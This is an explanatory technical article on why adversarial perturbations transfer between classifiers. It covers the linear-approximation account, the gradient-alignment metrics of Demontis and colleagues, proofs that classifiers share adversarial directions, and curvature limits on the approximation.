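# Limits of the linear approximation in explaining transferred adversarial attacks

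## Transfer attacks and the measures used to study them

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to its input that makes the model's output wrong. In the best-known cases, someone alters a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had identified the object correctly now misidentifies it. An attack computed on one model often works on another, even when the two have different architectures and training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare the change on their own model and use it on a system whose internals they have never seen.

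The usual explanation of transfer approximates the attacked model's error as a linear function near the original input. This approximation is enough to predict which attacks transfer and how well, but the predictions fail under some conditions.

### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier takes an input, such as an image's list of pixel values, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

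Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. The tool for this is the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that one pixel brightens. If the altered input fools the model, it is an adversarial example. (Attacks often miss, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, use "candidate adversarial image" for whatever an attack produces, successful or not.)

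A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change to an input, as measured by a norm. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The choice of norm usually depends on the data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used l1 to attack Android malware detectors because each input value recorded whether an app had a certain feature. A budget of 30 therefore allowed at most 30 edited features.

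Budgets in different norms are hard to compare by eye. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common l-infinity budget for these images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. If every value changes by the full amount, the change has an l2 length of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and an l1 length of about 96. However, an l2 budget of 1.74 does not limit each value to a change of 8/255. An attacker could spread the change evenly, or could raise three values from zero to full brightness (an l2 length of √3, about 1.73) and leave the rest unchanged.

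The same arithmetic shows how much "small" varies between studies. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 values per image, an l-infinity budget of 0.25 allows an l2 length of up to 7. Demontis and colleagues used l2 lengths of up to 5 on digits of that size. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an l-infinity budget of 16/255 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which allows an l2 length of up to about 24.

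### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each new point. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. "Ascent" would be a better word than "descent" because the attack moves up the gradient, and Demontis and colleagues use it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the iterative attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255 under a total budget of 16/255.

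FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole perturbation budget, while PGD uses each gradient only for a short step. Kurakin and colleagues similarly distinguish one-step methods, which often come from solving a linear approximation of the model, from iterative methods, which typically rely on no approximation.

The iterative attack is stronger than FGSM against the model it was computed on, but it can be weaker against other models. Wang and colleagues computed both attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, which misclassified 49.2% of the FGSM images and 99.6% of the iterative ones. When they gave the same images to a different network, VGG-16, it misclassified 54.6% of the FGSM images and only 36.5% of the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues had already found in 2016 that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones.

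### Surrogate and target

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a model they hold, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the model they want to fool, the target. Some papers call these the "substitute" and the "victim". A direct, or white-box, attack uses the target's own gradients and is the usual baseline for judging a transfer attack.

In the strict version of the setting, the attacker never queries the target. Demontis and colleagues trained their target on 5,900 digit images and their surrogate on 5,900 others, and never used the target to label the surrogate's data. A looser version allows queries. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to commercial classifiers run by Amazon and Google, fitted a surrogate to the answers, and got misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google.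 However, a surrogate fitted this way has learned to copy its target, whereas the linear explanation has to account for transfer between models that merely learned the same task.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks transfer far less readily. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, Wang and colleagues report that a targeted method that directly raises the chosen class's score succeeds on 22.8% of images against VGG-16 and 2.4% against a vision transformer, whose design is very different. An ordinary untargeted attack with momentum, which averages gradients over its steps, reaches 57.9% and 14.5%. Newer targeted methods do much better than 2.4%, but even the best rarely succeed against models trained to resist attacks.

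### What counts as a success

There is no agreed way to compute a transfer success rate. Wang and colleagues report the share of all adversarial images that the target misclassifies. Demontis and colleagues report the target's test error under attack, which is much the same measure. Both count mistakes that the target would have made anyway as successes for the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) avoids this by counting only the manipulated images that the target detector classified correctly before the attack.

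*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses a stricter measure. It considers only images that both models classify correctly when clean and that fool the surrogate once perturbed, and measures the fraction of these that also fool the target. It uses this conditional measure because the probability that an attack fools both models also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) nonetheless defines success as both models misclassifying.

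A hypothetical example shows how much the transfer rate can depend on the rule used to calculate it. Of 1,000 images, the surrogate classifies all correctly and the target classifies 900 correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 500 of those 900 images and on 50 of the other 100. Under attack, the target misclassifies 300 of the 500, 60 of the remaining 400, and all 100 that it misclassified before the attack.

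| Images counted | Success means | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Target wrong | 46% |
| The 900 the target had right | Target wrong | 40% |
| The 500 both models had right and that fool the surrogate | Target wrong | 60% |
| All 1,000 | Both models wrong | 35% |

The transfer rate for the same attack on the same pair of models can be anywhere from 35% to 60%, depending on which images are counted. This choice can probably also change the direction of a finding. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited how sharply each layer of their networks could respond to its input. This made each network harder to attack but raised the conditional transfer rate, which is the share of attacks that work on the surrogate that also work on the target. Because fewer attacks worked on the surrogate, a study that counted over all images might well have reported that the same intervention reduced transfer.

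Papernot and colleagues formally define transfer by counting every image on which the target's answer changes, even if the change corrects a mistake. Their experiments instead use the more familiar measure, the share of the surrogate's adversarial samples that the target misclassifies. When comparing models of the same type, they also tuned the attacks until the surrogate misclassified nearly every sample, which removes most of the difference between counting all samples and counting only those that fool the surrogate.

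A low transfer rate may only mean that the target also resists direct attacks. To account for this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a normalised rate alongside the raw one. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model theft, concludes that transferability results from different papers will not be comparable until there are agreed standards.

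### The tangent, and the 2014 hypothesis

A linear approximation replaces a function with its tangent at one point, using the function's value and slope there and assuming that the slope never changes. For example, f(x) = x² has a value of 1 and a slope of 2 at x = 1. The tangent at that point gives 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, and 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. The second step is ten times as long as the first, but its error is 100 times as large.

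The tangent was too low here, but it can also be too high. The function x − x² has slope 1 at x = 0, so the tangent predicts a gain of 1 for a step of 1. The function actually peaks at x = 0.5 and returns to zero at x = 1. For a loss with thousands of inputs, the tangent becomes a flat surface, and the predicted change in the loss is each input value's change times its entry in the input gradient, summed over all input values. Applied to the target model's loss, this sum predicts the effect of a transferred attack.

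The linear explanation of adversarial examples comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The paper argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples starts with a linear model, which scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x. Shifting every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The l-infinity size of the change is ε regardless of n, so many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score if they all move it in the same direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8/255 and every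 weight of absolute value 0.1, the score rises by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.17.

The paper hypothesizes that an attack built for a linear model should also damage neural networks, because designers favour components that respond almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. The attack did damage them in tests on MNIST, where FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear-type classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (a neural network built from linear pieces) to 89.4%.

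The linear view also offers a reason for transfer. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly in a direction that increases the loss. Models that learned similar weights from similar data will share many of these directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different models also make the same mistakes. On images that fooled the maxout network, the linear classifier picked the same wrong class 54.6% of the time, or 84.6% counting only images that both models got wrong. They conclude that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the errors that models have in common, but not all of them.

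The success of FGSM is weaker evidence that the loss is linear than it may seem, because it shows only that the slope at the starting point is a useful guide, which could also be true of a moderately curved loss. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. If the loss were linear, a perturbation sixteen times larger should have raised the error rate much more. There was room for it to rise, since an iterative attack exceeded 99%.

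*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict form of the hypothesis, under which the clean image and its FGSM version lie on the same linear piece of the network. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction, so the strict form is false. A looser form could still be true, because a line made of many short segments can be nearly straight. Whether it is straight enough to predict transfer depends on the models and the length of the step.

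Demontis and colleagues base their account of transfer on a linear approximation, which they say may hold for sufficiently small perturbations, and for larger ones when the model is linear or only slightly curved. The approximation can mislead when the loss or the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes) curves strongly, or when the perturbation budget is large enough to move the input far from the point where the attacker measured the slope. It can also mislead when the target has no useful gradient. For example, a decision tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps across them, so its tangent implies that no perturbation will ever have an effect.

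## The linear analysis of transfer and what it predicts

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula from the linear view of adversarial examples for how much a transferred attack should raise the target's loss. The formula uses only the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the clean input.

### Deriving the gain in the target's loss

Let x be the clean input, g the target's input gradient at x, ĝ the surrogate's, and δ the perturbation that the attacker adds to x. Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss at x + δ, so at this stage it is a number for each input and not a success rate. Replacing the target's loss with its tangent at x gives

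loss at x + δ ≈ loss at x + δ·g

The target's loss therefore increases by about δ·g (the sum of each value's change times its gradient entry), whatever δ the attacker picks.

The attacker cannot see g, so they pick the δ that raises the surrogate's loss the most. Under the same approximation, this means making δ·ĝ as large as possible within the budget ε. The answer depends on the norm:

- An l2 budget limits the length of δ, so δ should point straight along the surrogate's gradient: δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂.
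- An l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the best choice is the FGSM perturbation: δ = ε sign(ĝ).
- An l1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker should spend it where the gradient entry is largest. If each value can change by at most 1, as with the features of an Android app, the attack edits the features with the largest entries until the budget runs out.

If we ignore limits on individual values, the largest possible δ·ĝ is ε times the dual norm of ĝ. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the first-order gain of a direct attack is likewise ε times the dual norm of the target's own gradient.

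The last step is to put the attacker's δ into δ·g. For an l2 budget this gives

gain = ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. In a direct attack the angle is zero and the gain is ε‖g‖₂, the most that any perturbation of that length can achieve on a linear loss.

Suppose the target's gradient has norm 2, the cosine is 0.3 and the budget is 0.5. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, and a direct attack raises it by 1.0. If the target misclassifies the image once its loss has risen by 0.25, both attacks succeed. If the loss must rise by 0.6, only the direct attack succeeds, and the transferred attack would need a budget of 1.0.

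The cosine gives the ratio of the two gains only for l2 budgets. With two inputs, a target gradient of (3, 1) and a surrogate gradient of (1, −3) are at right angles, so their cosine is zero.

| Norm of the budget | Perturbation computed on the surrogate | Gain on the target | Gain of a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | ε(0.32, −0.95) | 0 | 3.16ε |
| l-infinity | ε(1, −1) | 2ε | 4ε |
| l1 | ε(0, −1) | −ε | 3ε |

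The l-infinity attack achieves half the direct gain although the gradients are orthogonal, and the l1 attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. Demontis and colleagues remark that the definition of alignment changes slightly for other norms. With thousands of inputs, the change may well be slight for l-infinity, because the sum runs over every entry and chance agreements and disagreements in sign tend to cancel. An l1 attack depends on only a few of the largest entries, so chance effects are less likely to average out.

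### Gradient size, alignment and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues define three metrics and average each over many inputs. The gradient size S is the dual norm of the target's gradient. It limits how much any attack can gain, regardless of the surrogate. The gradient alignment R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, so for l2 budgets the gain is ε × S × R.

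S depends partly on the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many standard networks, before any training, the l1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the input dimension. Quadrupling the number of pixels should then double the first-order gain of an l-infinity attack with the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected linear growth, but they did not account for the fact that designers initialize weights to smaller values when a unit has more inputs.

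S is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Multiplying a classifier's score by ten makes its gradient ten times as large without changing any of its decisions. In the experiments on digits, a logistic classifier had the largest S but was not the easiest model to attack. R does not have this problem because rescaling a model leaves the angle unchanged.

The third metric, the loss variability V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples from the same distribution:

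V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E averages over training sets. V does not follow from the expansion, which contains the gradient of one surrogate and nothing about others the attacker might have trained. The argument for it is informal. An irregular loss has local peaks where an iterative attack can get stuck, and if those peaks move whenever the training data change, the target probably does not share them. A linear loss has no local peaks to get stuck on, so V is really a first correction to the linear analysis.

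Demontis and colleagues write that the approximation may also hold for larger perturbations "if the classification function is linear or has a ...", for example because of strong regularisation (a penalty during training that keeps the weights small). They give no figure for how small the perturbation or the curvature has to be. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which studies attacks on speech recognition, still calls the first-order expansion a standard way to explain transfer, but concedes that the expansion does not fully describe arbitrarily large perturbations. Its own perturbations carry about one five-hundredth of the signal's energy, and it argues that first-order effects dominate at that size.

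### Six predictions

Demontis and colleagues do not set these out as a list, but all six follow if the losses of both models are exactly linear:

1. The gain in the target's loss grows in proportion to the budget.
2. For l2 budgets, the transferred gain divided by the direct gain equals the gradient alignment, at every budget.
3. A transferred attack never raises the target's loss more than a direct attack with the same budget.
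4. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the attack does not transfer. (As the table shows, this is strictly true only for l2 budgets.)
5. If the target's gradient is zero, no perturbation of any size can raise its loss.
6. The surrogate's gradient at the clean input is the best direction that surrogate can offer. Recomputing it after each step gains nothing, because the slope of a linear function is the same everywhere.

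These predictions concern the loss, but most studies report error rates. An attack on an image counts as a success once the loss passes a threshold that differs from image to image. The error rate can therefore rise faster or slower than the loss, and it stops rising at 100%.

Two of the predictions conflict with other results in the same study. Random forests have no useful gradient, yet transferred attacks fooled them, contrary to prediction 5. Some poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data, did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the target, contrary to prediction 3.

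Prediction 4 has become a design principle for defences. *DRIFT* (2025) passes inputs through different filters before a shared model and measures the squared cosine between the gradients computed through each pair of filters. It treats a low value as evidence that attacks will not transfer between them. Squaring removes the sign, so cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.25, even though on the linear analysis the first means that half the direct gain transfers and the second that the attack backfires.

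Prediction 6 looks doubtful for ordinary surrogates. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, attacked four ImageNet models with an l-infinity budget of 16/255, using a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate. Computing each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image raised the models' average error rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With a surrogate trained to resist attacks, the same change lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7%. Both versions of the attack take ten steps, so neither tests the gradient at the clean input alone, but the ordinary surrogate evidently yields a better direction than its plain gradient.

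### Experiments on differentiable models

The experiments by Demontis and colleagues date from 2018 and use small models. In the first set, classifiers distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, with l2 budgets from 0 to 5 and results averaged over ten random splits of the data. Three of the five kinds of differentiable classifier are linear: a support vector machine (SVM, which finds the widest gap between the classes), logistic regression and a ridge classifier. The other two are an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw a curved boundary, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Demontis and colleagues trained a high-complexity version of each kind with weak regularisation and a low-complexity version with strong regularisation. All of them misclassified only 1% to 3% of clean digits.

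The attack runs for up to 1,000 iterations to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, instead of stopping at the decision boundary. The table below gives results for each pair of models, with the weakly regularised version first.

| Classifier | Error under direct attack, budget 1 | Alignment with the same model trained on other data | Average error it causes as surrogate, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
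| Linear SVM | 96% / 19% | 0.14 / 0.88 | 22% / 69% |
| Logistic | 89% / 60% | 0.25 / 0.51 | 31% / 51% |
| Ridge | 100% / 83% | 0.18 / 0.47 | 21% / 43% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 17% / 10% | 0.67 / 0.87 | 57% / 68% |
| Neural network | 31% / 21% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 56% / 66% |

Strong regularisation makes a model harder to attack because it shrinks the model's input gradients. It also makes the model a better surrogate for attacking other models, because its gradient direction depends less on the particular training examples. By contrast, two weakly regularised linear SVMs that differ only in their training data have nearly perpendicular gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees).

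Demontis and colleagues connect the advantage of simpler surrogates to their lower V, and in the digit experiments surrogates with lower V did transfer better. But local peaks cannot fully explain this advantage, because the paper's attack maximises the classifier's score for the wrong class, and a linear classifier's score has no local peaks. The largest difference in the last column, from 22% to 69%, is between two linear SVMs. Alignment explains that difference, and V may matter more for the curved models.

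The attacker also needs little data. At budget 2, strongly regularised surrogates trained on a fifth of the surrogate data caused average errors of 39% to 64%, compared with 43% to 69% when trained on all of it. The weakly regularised linear SVM caused more errors when trained on the smaller set, 41% compared with 22%. This may be because the regularisation penalty has more influence when there are fewer examples to fit.

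The test of alignment as a predictor covered all 100 combinations of ten surrogates and ten targets. At budget 1, R had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. At budget 5, R had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the two models. Permutation tests, which reshuffle the data to measure how often chance alone produces a correlation this strong, gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for both.

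These correlations are impressive, but 36 of the 100 pairs are a weak test of the linear approximation. Six of the ten classifiers are linear, so both models in those pairs are linear and the formula follows from algebra, apart from the limits on pixel values. The 100 pairs also reuse the same ten models, so they are not independent observations. The correlations do show that the formula still works when error rate replaces loss, at least at a small budget, and when some of the models are nonlinear.

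At larger budgets the error ratio stops tracking alignment. When the strongly regularised linear SVM is the surrogate and the weakly regularised one is the target, R is 0.32. The transferred attack produced errors of 28%, 80% and 100% at budgets 1, 2 and 5, while the direct attack produced 96%, 100% and 100%, so the error ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.80 to 1.00. It rises because the direct attack's error rate is already close to 100% at budget 1, while the transferred attack's can still grow. Both models are linear, so the rise is not a failure of the linear approximation, but a study that tests prediction 2 with error rates could easily mistake it for an effect of curvature.

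The gain from an attack depends on the product of S and R, so alignment alone does not determine how much damage the attack does. The same surrogate has an alignment of 0.88 with a strongly regularised SVM trained on other data, but at budget 1 its attacks produced an error rate of only 14% on that SVM, half the rate on the weakly regularised target. The strongly regularised SVM is better aligned with the surrogate but has much smaller gradients.

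The second set of experiments uses DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The classifiers use 5,000 yes-or-no features of each app, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker may add up to 30 features to a malicious app but may not remove any, since removing one could break the malware. Success is the share of 1,000 malicious apps that are classified as legitimate when the detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate apps.

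Simpler surrogates again transferred better. With 30 added features, using them raised the average evasion rate from 43% to 62% for linear SVMs and from 58% to 62% for neural networks. The correlation between R and the error ratio was 0.69 with 5 added features, weaker than for digits. Alignment therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ratio, compared with over four fifths for digits. One likely reason is that R is the right ratio for l2 budgets, while the DREBIN attacks use l1 budgets.

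DREBIN also provides a good test of prediction 4. The strongly regularised neural network has an alignment of only 0.03 with the weakly regularised ridge classifier. With 30 added features, attacks computed on the network got 13% of malicious apps past this target, which missed 8% without an attack. Attacks computed on the strongly regularised ridge classifier, which has an alignment of 0.51 with the same target, got 100% past it.

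The authors tested the effect of regularisation separately for each kind of classifier by counting how many of the ten repetitions gave the expected result. The p-values are below 0.01 in nearly every case, and 0.02 for logistic and neural-network surrogates on DREBIN. With ten repetitions, a p-value below 0.01 means that all ten agreed, and 0.02 means that nine did. The tests are therefore strong evidence of the effect's direction, but they do not measure its size.

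Later measurements extend the link between alignment and transfer to larger models. *RobustBlack* (2024) computed the average cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. Targets trained to resist attacks aligned better with surrogates trained the same way than with ordinary surrogates, even when the models had very different architectures and sizes. Adapting an attack to a defended surrogate also made it less effective against ordinary models, as one would expect from the linear analysis.

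### Proofs that classifiers share adversarial directions

The formula does not explain why two separately trained models should have any alignment. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that simple classifiers unavoidably share some adversarial directions. They call a direction adversarial for a classifier at an input if moving the input far enough along it changes the classifier's answer from correct to wrong.

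Their first result concerns all linear classifiers that separate the same training set without error. One of these, the max-margin classifier, leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its weight vector w* is a weighted sum of the training points, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Any other separating classifier, with weights w and offset b, satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 at every training point. It follows that

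w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

where the offset b can enter the sum because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Every separating classifier therefore has positive alignment with w*, so a long enough step along w* (or against it, for points of the positive class) fools all of them. A refinement of the proof gives a minimum: the cosine is at least the classifier's own margin divided by the largest possible margin. A classifier with half the maximum margin has an alignment of at least 0.5 with w*.

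Two separating classifiers still need not align with each other. Both can point partly along w*, on opposite sides of it, and be at right angles to each other. Charles and colleagues illustrate a case where moving along one classifier's gradient never changes the other's prediction. So although the shared direction exists, an attacker who follows their surrogate's gradient may not find it.

The result also extends to linear classifiers that make some mistakes and come from separate training sets of size n. If B bounds the length of the weight vector, r bounds the length of the inputs, and each classifier is confidently right on all but a fraction ρ of its own training data, then with probability at least 1 − 4/n² a single shared direction works on at least

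(1 − 2ρ)n − 2Br√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each set. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and Br = 10, that is about 5,790 points. With Br = 40 the guarantee falls below zero.

For neural networks, the proof covers only a narrow class, those with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds up these outputs with non-negative weights and answers +1 if the total exceeds a threshold. This total is a convex function of the input, so the inputs that the network labels −1 form a convex region. If the network correctly classifies a training point a as −1 and a training point b as +1, the direction from a to b leads out of this region. In a convex region, a direction that leads out from one point eventually leads out from every point. Therefore, for every network of this kind that classifies a and b correctly, moving any input labelled −1 far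 enough in that direction changes its label to +1.

It is also a rather weak adversarial direction. It points from an example of one class towards an example of the other, and the theorem puts no limit on how far one has to go. The full step from a produces b, a real member of the other class. Charles and colleagues leave limits on the size of the perturbation to future work, so their theorems show that shared directions exist, but not that small shared perturbations do.

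Directions found for these ReLU networks also work on linear classifiers, but the reverse can fail. Take training points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) labelled +1 and a third at (0, −1) labelled −1. The max-margin direction for a linear classifier is straight up. A network that computes ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(−x₁ − ½), and answers +1 when the result is positive, also classifies all three points correctly, but its output doesn't depend on x₂, so no upward step from (0, −1) fools it. A long enough diagonal step towards (1, 1) fools both classifiers. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already constructed a task where attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, and concluded that models can both be vulnerable without being vulnerable to the same attacks.

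*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) drops the restriction to simple models but assumes that a generator function produces the images from random vectors. Under this assumption, two classifiers that rarely disagree on such images must share adversarial perturbations. The guarantee for a shared perturbation is weaker than the guarantee for a single classifier by twice the probability that the two classifiers disagree. If each errs on at most 1% of images, they disagree on at most 2%, so the guarantee weakens by at most four percentage points.

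Charles and colleagues also trained 50 SVMs and 50 neural networks on random samples of 10,000 MNIST digits and attacked them with perturbations of l-infinity norm up to 0.4. Attacks transferred well among SVMs and among networks. Attacks computed on networks fooled SVMs noticeably more than random noise did, but attacks computed on SVMs fooled networks only slightly more than noise. Charles and colleagues suggest that attacks from more complex models are more likely to transfer, which seems to be the opposite of what Demontis and colleagues found.

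The two findings are probably compatible, since Demontis and colleagues compare simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of classifier, while Charles and colleagues compare different kinds. How well a linear SVM attacks a neural network also depends heavily on regularisation. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues at budget 2, the weakly regularised network's error rate was 12% under attacks from the weakly regularised SVM and 68% under attacks from the strongly regularised one.

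## How far from an input the linear approximation holds

The linear analysis uses the target's gradient at the clean input. The gradient changes as the perturbation moves the input away from that point, and the more it changes, the less reliable the prediction becomes.

### The exact change in loss

Suppose the attacker adds the perturbation δ gradually, so that the input is at x + tδ once a fraction t of it is in place. At that moment the loss rises at the rate δ·g(x + tδ), where g(x + tδ) is the target's gradient at the current point. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the exact change:

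loss at x + δ − loss at x = ∫₀¹ δ·g(x + tδ) dt

The linear analysis replaces g(x + tδ) with its starting value, g(x), for every t, so the integrand is constant and the integral is δ·g(x). In the earlier example of f(x) = x², the slope climbs steadily from 2 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2, and its average, 3, equals the exact rise in f.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) uses this integral to bound the error for a direct attack. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% of its original length anywhere the perturbation can reach, the predicted gain is accurate to within 10%.

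The same argument gives a weaker guarantee for a transferred attack. The error can still be as large as ε times the change in the gradient, but the predicted gain is only ε‖g‖ cos θ, so the relative error can reach the relative change in the gradient divided by the alignment, cos θ. At an alignment of 0.3, a 10% change in the gradient allows a relative error of up to 33%.

### The second-order term and the crossover budget

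The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for a gradient that changes at a steady rate. It uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. For an l2 perturbation of length ε in the unit direction u,

gain ≈ ε‖g‖ cos θ + ½ε²κ, where κ = uᵀHu

Here κ is the curvature along the perturbation, or how fast the slope in direction u changes per unit of distance. The linear term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so they are equal in size at the budget

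ε* = 2‖g‖ cos θ / |κ|

At this budget, the actual gain is, to second order, twice the linear prediction if κ is positive and zero if κ is negative. At a tenth of this budget, the error is 10% of the prediction.

Suppose the target from the earlier example, with a gradient of norm 2 and an alignment of 0.3 with the surrogate, also has a curvature of 8. The crossover budget is 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 for the direct attack and 2 × 2 × 0.3/8 = 0.15 for the transferred one. The approximation fails at a smaller budget for the transferred attack because misalignment shrinks the linear term but doesn't necessarily shrink the curvature term.

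At a budget of 0.5, the linear analysis predicted a gain of 1.0 for the direct attack and 0.3 for the transferred attack. A curvature of 8 adds 1.0 to both, so the gains become 2.0 and 1.3, and the transferred attack achieves 65% of the direct gain instead of 30%. A curvature of −8 subtracts 1.0 from both, so the direct attack gains nothing and the transferred attack lowers the target's loss by 0.7.

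This comparison assumes that the curvature is the same along both perturbations, which may not be true. In the example, the transferred attack has the smaller crossover budget only if the curvature along it exceeds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. In the extreme case where all the curvature lies along the target's own gradient, the curvature along a perturbation at angle θ to the gradient is only 8 cos²θ, or 0.72. The transferred attack's crossover budget is then 1.67, more than three times that of the direct attack. Whether the approximation fails sooner for transferred attacks therefore depends on how the target's curvature varies with direction.

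### Why ReLU networks need a finite step

Many image networks use ReLU units, and for these the Hessian can be misleading. As long as no unit switches on or off, each one multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the network reduces to a chain of weighted sums and its scores are linear in the input. The Hessian of the scores is therefore exactly zero within each region where the same units are active, and the slope jumps at the region's edge.

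In a ReLU network, the curvature of the loss comes partly from crossing between linear regions. Consider a function that adds up ReLU units with thresholds at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Its slope rises by 1 every 0.01, so over a distance of 0.1 it is practically a parabola with a curvature of 100. Only a measurement over a finite distance can detect this curvature, because the function's second derivative is zero at almost every point.

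The rest of the curvature comes from the loss function, because cross-entropy is not linear in the scores. Suppose a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w assigns probability p to the correct class. The gradient of its loss has norm (1 − p)‖w‖, and the curvature along that gradient is p(1 − p)‖w‖². If p = 0.9 and ‖w‖ = 1, the decision boundary is 2.2 from the input. Moving the input there raises the loss by 0.59, but the linear approximation gives an increase of 0.22, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 even though the classifier is linear.

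All the curvature in this example lies along w, so it does not make the approximation fail sooner for transferred attacks. The error depends only on how far the score has moved, and a misaligned perturbation needs a larger budget to move it equally far. Applying the linear analysis to the classifier's score, which Demontis and colleagues maximised in their digit experiments, avoids this source of curvature.

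### Measures of curvature and linearity

| Measure | Definition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | The largest curvature κ over all unit directions | At one point |
| Global smoothness constant | The smallest L for which ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b | Everywhere |
| Finite-difference curvature | ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖/h for a unit direction z | Over a step of length h |
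| Local linearity error, γ | The largest gap between the loss and its tangent for any perturbation within the budget | Over the whole budget |

The largest eigenvalue describes the worst direction at a point, and most perturbations meet less curvature than that. (If the loss bends downwards, the relevant eigenvalue is the one with the largest absolute value.)

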